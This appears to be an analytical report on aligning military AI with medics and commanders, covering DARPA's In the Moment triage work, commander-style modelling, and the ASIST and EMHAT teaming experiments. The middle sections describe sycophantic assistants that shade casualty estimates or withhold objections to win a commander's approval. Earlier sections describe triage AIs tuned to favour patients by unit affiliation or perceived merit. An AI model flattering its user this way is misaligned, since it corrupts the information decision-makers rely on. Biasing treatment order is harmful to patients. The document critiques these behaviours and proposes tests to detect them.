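She should choose the second AI, even if all 100 cases matter to her equally. If she saw only the 20 value cases, as in a test built entirely from dilemmas, she would probably choose the first. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* argues more generally that rational delegation has to weigh an agent's values against its accuracy and the actions available to it. In a specific context, the best choice can be an agent whose values differ considerably from one's own. The paper also argues that delegating every kind of problem would require near-perfect agreement on values and complete trust in the agent's knowledge.

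McVay and colleagues describe their aim as AI "beyond competence", which assumes that the AI has already been shown to be competent. An experiment could test what happens when it hasn't. Researchers would build one AI that shares a medic's priorities but misjudges injuries, and another that judges injuries well but has different priorities, then let the medic choose between them after seeing decisions from each. If medics kept choosing the AI that shared their priorities, attribute alignment would be a cause of over-trust. If they noticed its medical errors and switched, the programme's results would be much more reassuring.

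Patients' outcomes would be the better test where researchers can measure or simulate them. *Over-Relying on Reliance* (2025) similarly criticises hospital research for still using trust, reliance and acceptance as the main proxies for the success of AI decision aids, and argues that tools judged this way run into unforeseen barriers in more open-ended evaluations. An AI that makes the same decisions as its user also can't correct her, which comes close to flattery when she is a commander asking for advice.

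### Encoding affiliation and merit

Many people would not want a medic to have some of the attributes. In the dilemma at the remote base, the rules told the medic to treat Americans and non-Americans neutrally, but the AI with an affiliation target of 90 chose the American because he was from the medic's unit. Treating him first may have been right, since internal injuries can be more urgent than a thigh wound. But the rules exclude the AI's reason for doing so, and it would presumably have made the same choice if the injuries had been swapped. The First Geneva Convention also allows only urgent medical reasons to determine the order of treatment.

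Merit raises the same problem, since it can make a more badly injured patient wait because of what he has done. In the bombing example, the AI with a high merit target treated the victim's moderately bleeding arm before the bomber's massive abdominal bleeding. Ravichandran and colleagues show a milder case, in which a car has injured a thief and a person who tried to stop him. The unsteered model treated the thief, whose injuries were more serious, while the steered model treated the other person for his "moral merit".

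The programme's terms for favouring one's own group have become gentler, either over time or between teams. Hu and colleagues, in 2024, counted it as a lack of fairness. Adams, Veenhuis and colleagues call almost the same tendency "ingroup bias", and McVay and colleagues call it "affiliation focus". This last, neutral name suits a psychological measure, because participants may answer more honestly if the researchers don't seem to disapprove. But the name also makes it easier to forget that an engineer who sets the target to 90 is programming a bias.

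Defenders can point out that medics already have these tendencies and that scoring them on a scale at least makes them visible. An army could inspect an AI's affiliation target before a mission, which it can't do with a person. Measuring a bias doesn't oblige anyone to reproduce it, and DARPA has ethicists and lawyers advising the programme. But software with a medic's bias could affect every patient in every unit that uses it, not just the patients one medic sees. A medic can also reconsider when she sees a dying prisoner, and she can answer for her decision afterwards.

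One use McVay and colleagues suggest is an AI that could act as a patient's advocate and follow the patient's priorities for treatment, such as accepting a riskier operation for a better chance of walking. This avoids part of the objection, because patients have a much stronger claim to have their own values decide their care than a medic has to have hers decide somebody else's.

For triage, the programme could fit the AI only to attributes that are legitimately up to the medic. Search or stay is a good candidate, because it can be defensible either to keep looking for casualties or to stay with those already found. The engineers would set affiliation to neutral for everyone and exclude merit. This would lower the alignment scores of medics who favour their own side, and might also lower their trust. The evaluation could measure the effect on trust by offering medics an AI that matches them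 on everything except affiliation and merit, and counting how many still choose it over the baseline.

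## What an AI staff assistant would have to learn about its commander

In the Moment fits an AI to a few attributes that matter in triage. A commander's staff learn much more about her, such as how much risk she accepts, how long a briefing she will sit through and which decisions she wants to make herself. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for US Army Futures Command on the difficulties of pairing soldiers with AI, observes that the best staffs internalise their commander's style and needs over time. It adds that soldiers in the best small units can recognise one another in the dark by silhouette and gait.

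People learn a commander's style without anyone writing it down, but software needs it in a form it can store. A developer would have to represent that style as variables, estimate them from the commander's actions, keep the estimates current and discard them when somebody else takes command. The developer would then have to test the assistant on decisions that were not used to make the estimates.

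### Turning style into variables

A commander's style matters only in decisions on which competent commanders can differ, as medics do over In the Moment's dilemmas. The assistant has no style to learn where doctrine, an army's official guidance on how to fight, allows only one answer.

Four variables would cover much of what a staff officer learns in the first few months:

| Variable | What the software could measure | Example |
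|---|---|---|
| Risk accepted | How much chance of success she gives up to avoid one expected casualty | 2.5 percentage points |
| Detail wanted | The length of the briefings she reads to the end | One page and a map |
| Tempo | The time she takes to decide once she has the options | 40 minutes |
| Delegation | The kinds of decision she leaves to others | Resupply, but not artillery fire |

A single value for each variable may not be enough. A commander who takes risks when attacking may be cautious in defence, and an average of the two would describe her badly in both.

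*Commander Behavior and Course of Action Selection in JWARS* (Vakas, Prince and colleagues, 2001) describes programming a commander's behaviour into the Joint Warfare System, an American simulation of military campaigns. One component assessed the situation and chose a course of action using a model of doctrine, and a second biased the decisions towards a particular commander's leadership style. A staff assistant could separate doctrine from style in the same way, which would let engineers switch off the style component and see how much it had changed the recommendation.

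Personality tests are a less promising source. From the Green Notebook's *My Commander Is Available 24/7* describes D6.1, an AI persona that a staff officer built to replicate a Colonel Neal. The officer used the colonel's written guidance and his results from Myers-Briggs, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types. The guidance is probably more useful, since an assistant can't infer from a personality type how many casualties the colonel would risk for a bridge. But the guidance describes how he wants to command, which may differ from how he decides under pressure.

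### Learning from orders, choices and corrections

A commander's past orders show what she did in real situations. But they usually leave out the options she rejected, and an order to attack at dawn may reflect a deadline from higher headquarters rather than boldness.

*Capturing a Commander's Decision Making Style* (2017) proposes a way to learn how a commander makes decisions from past behaviour in naval warfare. It uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a person's actions. The researchers also modelled the commander's focus and beliefs at each stage of a decision, so that the software could generalise across problems and recommend what the commander might have done. They designed scenarios in an online naval game to compare rational, intuitive and spontaneous styles.

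The method can mistake a commander's circumstances for her values. If she delays an attack because she is exhausted, software with no record of her exhaustion may infer that she puts a high value on waiting. It may then recommend delay when she is well rested.

Paired choices reduce this problem because the researcher controls both options. Suppose a commander has to choose how to take a bridge:

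- Plan A has a 70 per cent chance of success and ten expected casualties.
- Plan B has a 50 per cent chance of success and four expected casualties.

If she picks A, she has refused to give up 20 percentage points of success to avoid six casualties, so she values avoiding one casualty at less than 20 ÷ 6 ≈ 3.3 points. If A's chance of success drops to 60 per cent and she switches to B, she has given up ten points to avoid six casualties, so she values avoiding one casualty at more than 10 ÷ 6 ≈ 1.7 points. The value is therefore between 1.7 and 3.3 points, if she is consistent and would decide the same way with real soldiers.

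Learning from corrections requires the least effort from the commander, because she makes them anyway. If she keeps cutting the weather section from her briefings, the assistant can shorten it. Silence is harder to interpret, since she may have approved a paragraph or never read it.

### How many decisions it takes

Most commanders make too few comparable decisions for software to learn their style precisely. Suppose a commander picks the bolder of two options 70 per cent of the time. The 95 per cent margin of error after n choices is roughly:

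Margin = 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ n)

| Choices observed | Margin | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 points | 50% to 90% |
| 100 | 9 points | 61% to 79% |
| 320 | 5 points | 65% to 75% |

After 20 choices, the assistant can hardly tell her from a commander with no preference, who would have about a 6 per cent chance of picking the bolder option at least 14 times. Even 100 choices are too few to show how her style varies. If half of them concern attack and half defence, the margin of error on the difference between the two is about 18 percentage points, so the assistant could easily miss that a commander is ten points bolder in attack.

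If a commander makes one comparable choice a week, the assistant would need nearly two years to collect 100, and by then many commanders are about to move on. She could answer 100 invented dilemmas in an afternoon, at two minutes each, but her answers might not match what she does in the field.

The assistant could also start from the average for similar commanders and adjust it as it observes the new commander's choices. Suppose similar commanders pick the bolder option 50 per cent of the time, and the engineers give that average the weight of 20 choices. If the new commander then picks the bolder option in 14 of her first 20 choices, the estimate is (10 + 14) ÷ 40 = 60 per cent. This keeps a few unusual decisions from shifting the estimate too far, but the assistant takes longer to recognise an unusual commander.

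Commanders also change, particularly after a serious mistake, so old choices should gradually count for less. If each choice counts 5 per cent less than the one after it, a choice from 14 decisions ago has about half the weight of the latest. But the margin then never falls below about 14 points, however long the commander serves, so an assistant that adapts quickly to changes in the commander's style can only estimate that style roughly.

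When a new commander takes over, the assistant should reset its estimate of how often the commander makes bold choices. Suppose it has recorded 100 choices by the old commander, 70 of them bold, and the new one picks the bolder option only 30 per cent of the time, or in 6 of her first 20 choices. If the software adds those 20 choices to the old record, it will estimate (70 + 6) ÷ 120 = 63 per cent and treat a cautious commander as a bold one. If it starts again from the average, counted as 10 bold choices in 20, it will estimate (10 + 6) ÷ 40 = 40 per cent. It can keep its data on the unit, such as how long the vehicles take to refuel.

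The same problem comes up every night if a deputy takes over while the commander sleeps. The assistant would need a profile for each of them and a reliable way to determine who is in charge. The army would also have to guard the profiles, since an enemy who stole one could use it to predict the commander's next move.

### Models of commanders and their AI partners

Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, model how a person and an AI might keep learning from each other during an operation. They track the person's expertise, the AI's competence, their shared awareness of the situation, the person's trust, the AI's authority and the person's mental workload. The AI's authority changes according to this equation:

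Rate of change of authority = k₁ × trust + k₂ × shared awareness − k₃ × uncertainty

They tried the model on an imaginary strike on a coastal city. A cyberattack would shut down the city's air-defence servers for an hour to let aircraft in, but it might also cut hospital data links. A human planner and an AI have to weigh the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Trust starts at 0.40, shared awareness at 0.25 and uncertainty at 0.35, and the three k values are 0.45, 0.35 and 0.25. The initial rate is therefore:

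0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18

The AI's authority rises at first. Later in the simulated hour, trust collapses, the AI loses its authority, and the military advantage falls with it. The strike counts as proportionate for only 44 per cent of the hour, so the planners would have to delay, abandon or redesign it.

Maathuis and Cools write that the AI's autonomy adjusts to the person's preferences, but none of their equations contains those preferences. Two commanders with the same trust and awareness would get an AI with the same authority, even if one of them wanted to decide everything herself. The model could account for preferences if the k values varied between commanders. With a k₃ of 0.80, for example, the initial rate would be about −0.01, so a cautious commander's AI would lose authority from the start. In the imaginary strike, however, an oversight policy sets the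 k values.

Two other equations each seem to contain a sign error. As printed, one subtracts what appears to be the quality of the AI's explanations from the growth of trust, so better explanations would make people trust the AI less. The other makes workload grow more slowly when the person does more work by hand. The accompanying text describes the opposite in both cases.

No commander took part in the test. The simulation reproduced behaviour that Maathuis and Cools expect from doctrine, such as the AI losing autonomy under uncertainty. They count this in the model's favour, but they had already written that loss of autonomy into the equation for authority. They also cite an experiment in which van den Bosch and colleagues tried structured co-learning with people and a robot in a search-and-rescue exercise. The co-learning could improve people's understanding of the robot, but did not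 necessarily improve the team's performance.

Chinese researchers have simulated commanders for a different purpose, which is to take the human commander's place in simulations of joint campaigns (Jia, Ming and Ge, 2025, *Virtual commander's operational decision-making model based on thinking simulation*). The simulated commanders in existing systems made poor decisions, which made it hard to test plans without people. *Chinese scientists create and cage world's first AI commander*, an article by Chen in the South China Morning Post, reports that a virtual commander from Jia's team mirrors a human commander's experience, thought patterns, personality and even flaws. It has supreme command in computer war games, but the researchers confine it to a laboratory at a military college in Shijiazhuang.

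Copying a commander's flaws makes much more sense in a war game, where planners want to know what a real person would do, than in an adviser, which should catch the commander's mistakes. D6.1 partly fills both roles, because it replicates the colonel but also gives his staff feedback and recommendations.

D6.1 is the only one of these systems known to have been used by a real commander's staff. Its creator refined it on actual staff work, and the regiment also used AI in a command-post exercise, where staff practise running a headquarters. The creator reports that each round of changes made the persona "more aligned and effective". This is one officer's opinion of their own tool, and they offer no comparison with a human colleague or an ordinary chatbot.

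### Adapting the form of advice and its content

An assistant can adapt the length, order and timing of its advice without changing the content, which includes options, estimates, warnings and a recommendation. Of these, only the recommendation should depend on who is in command, because it combines facts with the commander's view of which risks are worth taking.

The two plans for the bridge show how this could work. Each plan's score is its chance of success minus the expected casualties multiplied by the commander's value for avoiding one:

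| | Chance of success | Expected casualties | Score at 2.5 points per casualty | Score at 4 points per casualty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 70% | 10 | 70 − 25 = 45 | 70 − 40 = 30 |
| Plan B | 50% | 4 | 50 − 10 = 40 | 50 − 16 = 34 |

The assistant should recommend A to the first commander and B to the second, but give both commanders the same chances of success and casualty estimates for each plan. If it lowers its estimate for A to six casualties because the first commander likes bold plans, it is flattering her.

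AI researchers use the term sycophancy for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. One likely cause is that developers train language models partly on people's ratings of answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A staff assistant that learned from its commander's corrections would be pushed towards sycophancy in a similar way, because she would immediately correct an objection she disliked but might not discover for weeks that the assistant should have raised one.

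A staff owes its commander dissent when a plan is bad. Suppose a commander favours 100 plans over a year, of which 80 are sound and 20 are flawed, and three assistants review them:

| Assistant | Flawed plans it objects to | Sound plans it objects to | Agrees with her | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15 of 20 | 10 of 80 | 75 times | 85 |
| Trained on her approval | 5 of 20 | 2 of 80 | 93 times | 83 |
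| Perfect imitation of her | 0 of 20 | 0 of 80 | 100 times | 80 |

The assistant trained on the commander's approval gives nearly as many correct verdicts as the independent one and interrupts her much less, so she would probably prefer it. But it lets 15 flawed plans through without a warning, while the independent assistant lets through five.

In *Mastering Human-Machine Warfighting Teams* (2024), the RAND analyst Ryseff gives a more general reason not to make an AI think like its user, arguing that the armed forces should build AI whose skills complement people's. A bomb detector that finds only a few devices, all of which soldiers would have missed, can be more useful than one that finds many obvious ones. By the same reasoning, an assistant that flags only the problems its commander already notices adds little to her judgement.

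He also writes that experiments have repeatedly found that explanations make people defer to AI more without making the team more accurate, though Spillner and colleagues found no significant effect on over-reliance. If he is right, an assistant that agrees with a commander and explains why could make her more confident in a bad plan.

In September 2026 DARPA invited small companies to develop a way to detect AI systems that bias their users or impair their judgement. It cited Alessa and colleagues (2025) on cognitive biases that language models' output can cause, and Dohnány and colleagues (2025) on feedback loops between chatbots and mental illness, as evidence of the danger. The companies would place AI agents in a simulated market and compare their bids with people's. At least one agent would stand in for the human user, so that researchers could see whether the AI under test encouraged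 delusions or eroded military discipline.

DARPA chose markets because economists know a lot about how people behave in them, and because no one has to define harmful traits before running the test. The test may miss the sycophancy that matters most in a headquarters, because an AI could bid sensibly against strangers and still lower a casualty estimate for a commander whose approval it had learned to win.

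Losing dissent matters more if AI also replaces some of the people who would have objected. *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends smaller, AI-enabled staffs that can produce better options faster. It also stresses that people must verify the AI's recommendations and take over if the networks fail. Five officers using one assistant adapted to their commander may be worse at spotting her mistakes than 20 officers with no assistant, even if they plan much faster.

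*Trust in AI* (Balis and O'Neill, 2022), a paper for the British defence think tank the Royal United Services Institute, puts more of the responsibility on commanders and their organisations. Balis and O'Neill argue that future commanders must understand their artificial teammates well enough to work with them and to challenge them. They expect this to require changes to training, careers and the size and make-up of headquarters, because better technology alone can't produce the right level of trust.

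The research ended in February 2022, before chatbots were in wide use, and dealt with AI that had narrow tasks. A commander will find it harder to challenge an AI that agrees with her, because a recommendation that matches her instincts gives her little reason to look for an error. This is a stronger objection to personalising what the AI says than to personalising how it says it.

### Why adapt at all

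An assistant that treated every commander alike would also cause mistakes. If a commander who usually reads one page is given 12, she may miss the warning on page nine. A good staff officer who knows this puts the warning first. Adapting the form of advice can make dissent more effective, as long as the assistant doesn't leave out objections to save space.

Adaptation can also save the commander's time. If her staff can check a draft against her known preferences when she is unavailable, they can fix what she would obviously reject and bring her only the decisions she needs to make. D6.1's creator found it convenient not to have to account for each of the colonel's traits separately. The staff still need to remember that the persona's approval only predicts the colonel's.

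An assistant could use a model of the commander's style to look for her likely mistakes and challenge them instead of copying them. If the records show that she tends to underestimate fuel when she plans in a hurry, the assistant could check the fuel first whenever time is short. None of the systems described here works this way, and some commanders might not welcome it.

The commander can also adapt to the assistant. Ryseff recommends putting prototype AI into exercises so that people learn its strengths and weaknesses by working with it, as they would with a new colleague. A commander who took a familiar assistant from one post to the next would not have to learn these again, at least until its next major update, and the software would need less data about her.

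### Testing the assistant

Researchers could test whether the assistant has learned a commander's style by asking it to predict decisions of hers that were left out of its training data. They would compare its predictions with those of a staff officer who knows her well and those of software that follows doctrine alone. If the officer does much better, the assistant has missed something that people pick up. If the doctrine-only software does just as well as the assistant, what the assistant learned about her has not improved its predictions.

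Researchers should also compare the assistant with a very simple rule, such as always predicting that the commander will pick the bolder option. If she does so 70 per cent of the time, the rule will be right in about 35 of 50 decisions. An assistant that gets 40 right scores 10 percentage points higher, but the margin of error on its score is about 11 points, so the improvement could be luck. Holding back 50 of her 100 recorded choices for the test also leaves only 50 to learn from.

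A high score on this test isn't enough, since an assistant that imitated her perfectly would get every prediction right and never object. Researchers need to test its advice separately. They could give it the same situation twice, once with a bold commander's profile and once with a cautious one's, and check that the estimates, options and warnings stay the same. Missing options matter particularly when the machine writes the plans itself, as in the US Air Force's battle-management experiments, because the commander may never learn that an alternative existed.

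Researchers could test an assistant for deference by planting errors in plans and changing the name of the person who proposed each plan. If the assistant objects to 15 of 20 flawed plans from a junior officer but only five of the same 20 when they come from the commander, it can find most of the flaws but has learned not to mention many of them to her.

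## DARPA's ASIST: measuring whether an AI adviser improves a team

Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST), a four-year programme that DARPA announced in 2019, tested whether an AI adviser could help people work together. The software watched a team at work, inferred what each member knew and intended, predicted what they would do next and sent them advice. Unlike In the Moment, ASIST did not try to make an AI decide as one particular person would.

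People make such inferences all the time. Someone who sees a colleague push a locked door can guess that she thought it was open. Psychologists call this ability theory of mind, and a machine theory of mind is software that attempts the same thing. DARPA's call for proposals, *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)* (2019), barred the contractor running the experiments from building any of the AI and required the social scientists to register their hypotheses in advance. These safeguards were sensible, because the developers would otherwise have been evaluating their own software.

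The programme's targets for trust were less careful. *Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams (ASIST)*, a set of DARPA slides (Elliott and Sandberg, 2021), lists a goal that more than 75 per cent of users would report trusting the AI in the second phase, and more than 95 per cent in the third. A likeable adviser could have met both targets even if its advice was useless. A more demanding goal was that, by the third phase, teams with an AI would adapt to disruptions in 60 per cent less time than human teams.

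### Predicting what players know and do

ASIST ran its experiments in Minecraft, a video game that researchers can easily modify. *Evaluating Artificial Social Intelligence in an Urban Search and Rescue Task Environment* (Freeman, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes Study 2, in which 64 teams of three searched a virtual building for victims in 15-minute missions. Six AI systems from different research groups made predictions about the players but gave no advice. Human observers watched videos of the missions and made the same predictions.

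Players could leave numbered blocks to tell each other what was in a room, but the researchers deliberately taught them conflicting meanings for the numbers. Two players learned that block 1 meant "no victim here" and block 2 meant "regular victim here", while the third learned the reverse. If one of the first two leaves block 1 at an empty room, the third will probably go in to look for a victim. To predict this, software has to keep track of what the third player believes as well as what is in the room.

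| What the AI had to work out | Result of guessing |
|---|---|
| The team's final score | 0 on the researchers' scale |
| Which partial map each player had | 17% correct |
| Which meanings each player had learned for the blocks | 33% correct |
| Whether a player would enter a room that a teammate had marked | A random yes or no |

The AI systems generally did better than guessing, but the human observers did better than all of them on all four tests. On average, people beat guessing by 0.47 and the AI systems by 0.35. The AI systems fell furthest behind people on the two tests involving false beliefs, which most require a theory of mind. The comparison isn't exact, because the AI systems read the game's data log while people mainly used video and sound.

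The score predictions are less impressive than they look. Freeman and colleagues measured them as follows:

Accuracy = 1 − (typical error ÷ average team score)

The typical error here is the root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large mistakes. Suppose teams average 400 points with a standard deviation of 80. Software that predicted 400 for every team would have a typical error of 80 and an accuracy of 1 − 80/400 = 0.8, even though it used no information about individual teams. The last prediction also came 14 minutes into a 15-minute mission, when teams had already scored most of their points.

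### Making players need each other

The researchers designed tasks that forced players to cooperate, because an adviser on teamwork has little to do if each player can work alone. In Study 3, another search-and-rescue exercise, each player had a different role. Only the medic could diagnose and stabilise victims. The engineer could clear rubble and see which rooms might collapse, and the transporter moved fastest and could detect victims from outside a room. A critically injured victim needed the medic and a teammate close by at the same time. The researchers also disrupted the first mission with falling rubble and the second with the loss of the shared map.

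Study 4, the final one, switched to bomb disposal. Players bought red, green and blue tools but could carry only two colours at once. Some bombs needed all three colours in the right order, and applying the first tool started a 15-second countdown. A player with red and blue tools who started on a red-green-blue bomb would need a teammate with a green tool to arrive within seconds. Some bombs were linked and went off if defused in the wrong order. Teams had ten minutes in the field but could stop the clock by voting to go to a shop, where they could plan and buy tools for as long as they liked. *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023) notes that teams' choice of tools gave teammates more opportunities to depend on each other.

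The advisers in both studies gave advice about teamwork. They could suggest, for example, that a player help a teammate, or point out that one player lacked information that another had. They could not solve the task for the players, and they had no hidden information about where the victims or bombs were.

Pynadath, Gurney and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of Teamwork-Level Interventions*, describe how one of the Study 3 advisers, built at the University of Southern California, chose what to say. It held beliefs about qualities such as the team's coordination and motivation, expressed as probabilities, and updated them as it received new evidence. To use invented figures, suppose it starts with a 50 per cent probability that a team coordinates well. Well-coordinated teams ignore 20 per cent of requests for help, and badly coordinated ones ignore 60 per cent. After one ignored request,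 the probability of good coordination becomes:

(0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 25 per cent

After a second, it falls to 10 per cent. The adviser then estimates how much each possible message would improve teamwork and sends the most promising one. The weak point is that the developers set the strength of each link by hand, such as how strongly an ignored request counts as evidence about coordination. They relied on background knowledge and what they call "significant guesswork".

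### What the researchers counted

Mission score is the simplest measure of a team's results, but it also reflects how good the players are at Minecraft. The researchers therefore measured how teams worked as well as what they achieved. Software from Carnegie Mellon University estimated a team's effort, use of skills, strategy and communication throughout each mission. According to *Predicting Team Performance from Communications in Simulated Search-and-Rescue* (2025), it did this without interacting with the players.

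Synchronisation is how well teammates time their work together. If the medic reaches a critical victim 40 seconds before the nearest teammate, the medic has lost that time. In Study 3, software from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition mapped which tasks depended on which and reported changes in what each player was doing.

Timing data can be hard to interpret, though. *Interventions by Artificial Socially Intelligent Agents in Collaborative Environments* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2023) points out that a long gap between finding a victim and evacuating him may mean the team stabilised several victims and gathered them in one place to evacuate them together. This takes more coordination than moving each victim as soon as someone finds him, but in the timing data it may look like poor synchronisation.

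Compliance, meaning whether players do what someone asks or advises, measures reliance, so researchers also need to know whether the advice was good.

Players also rated their team and their adviser after each mission. In Study 4, for example, they indicated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the adviser was trustworthy, that they felt comfortable depending on it and that its recommendations had improved their score.

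### Whether the advisers improved the score

ASIST's published results do not show that AI advisers generally improved teams' scores. Study 3 was better designed to test this because it included teams with no adviser and teams with a human one. *Individual and team profiling to support theory of mind* (Bendell, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes 113 teams, of which 15 had no adviser, 14 had a human adviser and 84 had one of six AI advisers. Pynadath and colleagues were surprised to find that even teams with a human adviser did not perform significantly better than teams with none.

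The null result for human advice partly reflects the small groups. With 15 teams in one group and 14 in the other, a simple comparison would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of slightly more than one standard deviation, enough to lift an average team above about 85 per cent of the teams without an adviser. Few coaches could achieve that in two 17-minute missions, so the study could easily have missed a smaller but worthwhile benefit.

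The University of Southern California's adviser shows why several measures were useful. Its 13 teams had the worst mission scores of any group but the best ratings for collective effort, ahead even of the teams with a human adviser. An evaluator who looked only at effort would have picked it as the best adviser. Pynadath and colleagues suggest that these teams started with less gaming skill, and that the adviser did badly partly because it sent few messages and had no model of the task. It was also meant to improve teamwork and had no direct incentive to raise the score.

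Bendell and colleagues reported more encouraging results in 2024. When they pooled the results for the six AI advisers, they found a "strong positive impact" on teams with low potential, as judged from tests the players took beforehand. But they had only 15 teams without an adviser for comparison, or about four for each of the four types of team they distinguished.

Study 4 was much larger, with 1,160 trials, but less suited to showing whether an adviser improves a team, because no teams played without one. Each team had one of two working AI advisers, ATLAS from Carnegie Mellon or RITA from Dynamic Object Language Labs and MIT. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* (2025) reports no clear performance benefit compared with "what might be expected from human-only teams", which is an expectation rather than a result measured in a control group.

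The paper reports some benefits for high-potential teams, which seemed to respond better to advice about sharing out the work. In Study 3, low-potential teams seemed to benefit instead. Both findings may be right, since the tasks and advisers changed between the studies. But chance is also a plausible explanation, because the overall effect is weak and the group that benefits changed from one study to the next. To rule it out, researchers would have to say in advance which teams they expect to benefit and then assign advisers at random within each type of team.

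Adam Fouse of Aptima, the company that helped run the experiments, similarly said in ASU News' *Teaching AI about social intelligence through Minecraft* that the AI's ability to provide the right information at the right time was "a bit limited". He said AI as a real-time team member was still in the future.

### Messages that may have got in the way

The content of the advice may help explain the results. *The Role of Artificial Theory of Mind in Supporting Human-Agent Teaming Interactions* (Williams, Bendell and colleagues, 2023) sorts the messages from the Study 3 advisers by purpose. About 30 per cent were encouragement, and another 14 per cent stated what the AI had inferred about a player's mind, as in "Blue, it seems you need some help to rescue a critical victim."

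Teams that got more of these mind-reading messages had lower scores, with a correlation of −0.29. Blue presumably knew already that he needed help, so the message took up his attention without giving him new information. But the AI may also have sent more such messages to teams that were already struggling. When Williams and colleagues used the share of these messages among all messages instead of their number, the correlation almost disappeared (−0.08). An adviser can therefore use a theory of mind to decide what to say without telling people what it has inferred about them.

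Bendell and colleagues (2023) found that encouragement was also associated with worse results for some advisers. The most common message of this type was "Keep going! Do your best teamwork", which could apply to any team at any time. For one adviser, reminders about marking rooms were associated with fewer markers. Players may have ignored the reminders, or the adviser may have sent them to teams that were already leaving few markers. The analysis was exploratory, with about 14 teams per adviser and many correlations tested, so some of the links are probably coincidences.

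Comparing a team before and after a message doesn't solve the problem. Pynadath and colleagues report that players ignored requests less often after the adviser pointed out the behaviour in 12 of 18 trials. If each trial were equally likely to go either way, a result at least this good would occur about 12 per cent of the time. The adviser also sent its message only after a player had ignored several requests, and an unusually bad spell tends to be followed by a better one even without a message. In a fairer test, the software would pick a moment to give advice, then send or withhold the message at random. Since each mission has several such moments, researchers could learn a good deal about advice even from a modest number of teams.

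### Team profiles and ratings of the adviser

*Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* used Study 4 to examine which teams liked their advisers. The University of Central Florida researchers who wrote it had also developed the player profiles it tests. Each profile has two parts. Taskwork potential covers sense of direction and video game experience. Teamwork potential covers ability to read emotions from photographs of eyes, a sociable style of taking the lead, and attitudes to working in groups. Players counted as high in either part if they scored above the median on at least two of its measures, and a team's profile was the one shared by most of its members.

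| Team profile | Completed trials |
|---|---|
| Low taskwork, low teamwork | 446 |
| Low taskwork, high teamwork | 353 |
| High taskwork, low teamwork | 204 |
| High taskwork, high teamwork | 92 |

Teams with higher teamwork or taskwork potential rated their advisers more favourably, and teams high in both gave the best ratings. The differences were modest. By a standard calculation from the published statistics, teamwork potential accounted for about 6 per cent of the variation in ratings and taskwork potential for about 4 per cent.

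The players' opinions of their own teams depended partly on how well they had scored, but their ratings of the adviser did not depend significantly on the score. This doesn't prove that their trust was badly calibrated, because a team's score doesn't always reflect the quality of its adviser. If the advice made little difference to the score, players were right not to judge the adviser by it.

It is harder to explain why ratings depended on who the players were. All the teams used one of the same two advisers, so the differences between profiles probably did not come from the software alone. High-potential teams may have benefited more from the advice, in which case the advisers deserved the higher ratings these teams gave them. Or their members may be more positive about teammates of any kind. *Artificial social intelligence in teamwork* raises both possibilities, and the ratings are consistent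 with either.

Researchers could separate them by giving each type of team a good adviser in some missions and a deliberately poor one in others. Suppose high-potential teams rate the good adviser 5.5 out of 7 and the poor one 5.3, while low-potential teams rate them 4.5 and 2.5. The high-potential teams trust their advisers more, but the low-potential teams are much better at telling a good adviser from a bad one. Study 4 can provide only an average rating for each type of team, which would hide this difference. Researchers could also check the claim that the adviser "improved our team score" directly, by comparing each type's scores with and without an adviser.

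The number of trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The 1,095 completed trials involved only 276 people, one of whom took part in 131. The main tests treated each trial as a separate team, so they counted some people's opinions many times. Participants were mostly young men, with an average age of 20, whereas a military headquarters would have older staff who know each other and their jobs.

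The advisers kept no record of players from one mission to the next, so someone on her hundredth mission got much the same advice as a beginner. Teams that had played together two to ten times scored lower than both new teams and more experienced ones. The lower-scoring teams may have been experimenting, but without a record of their earlier missions, the advisers could not have recognised this.

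### EMHAT's simulated teammates

Experiments like these are slow and expensive. Players in Study 2 spent three and a half hours on the experiment, and a whole team had to be available at once. Arizona State University, which collected the data, reached 1,160 trials in Study 4 by holding Minecraft competitions and giving prizes.

DARPA's later effort, Exploratory Models of Human-AI Teams (EMHAT), aims to use simulated people instead. According to DARPA's *EMHAT*, researchers use generative AI, expert feedback and AI-assembled knowledge bases to create varied "digital twins" of human teammates, which then work with an AI system on tasks that resemble military ones. A developer could run thousands of missions overnight and test situations too rare or dangerous to stage with people.

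The first of EMHAT's two measures is the rate at which the human-machine team completes its tasks, compared with a baseline. This requires the comparison that Study 4 lacked. How informative that comparison is depends on the baseline, because a simulated team with no AI is much easier to beat than one with a good human adviser.

The second is how the AI adapts to simulated human behaviour, both explicit and implicit. In the bomb-disposal task, a teammate might say she has run out of green tools (explicit) or just stop in front of a bomb (implicit). An AI that adapts well would send someone with a green tool in either case. But adaptation isn't always an improvement, since an AI that changed the plan every time somebody paused would get in everyone's way.

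The main risk is circularity, because AI-made people may behave in ways that suit an AI. If the same kind of language model writes the advice and plays the teammate, the teammate may understand hints that would puzzle a real person. It may also read every message in full, while a real player with a bomb about to explode ignores it. Suppose a team completes 60 of 100 tasks alone, and an AI sends a useful hint on each of the other 40:

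| | Extra tasks completed thanks to hints | Tasks lost to interruptions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated teammates | 36 | 0 | 96 |
| Real people | 12 | 12 | 60 |

The simulation would show a large improvement from an adviser that doesn't help real teams. The second measure has the same problem, because an AI could score well by learning the habits of simulated people and then misread real people.

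Varied personalities reduce the risk only if the simulated people differ in the ways that matter. A hundred digital twins with different backstories may all be equally patient and willing to take advice because they run on the same underlying model. The simulation could still help find obvious faults, since an AI that confuses even cooperative simulated teammates will probably confuse people too. It is much less useful as evidence that an AI is ready for real users.

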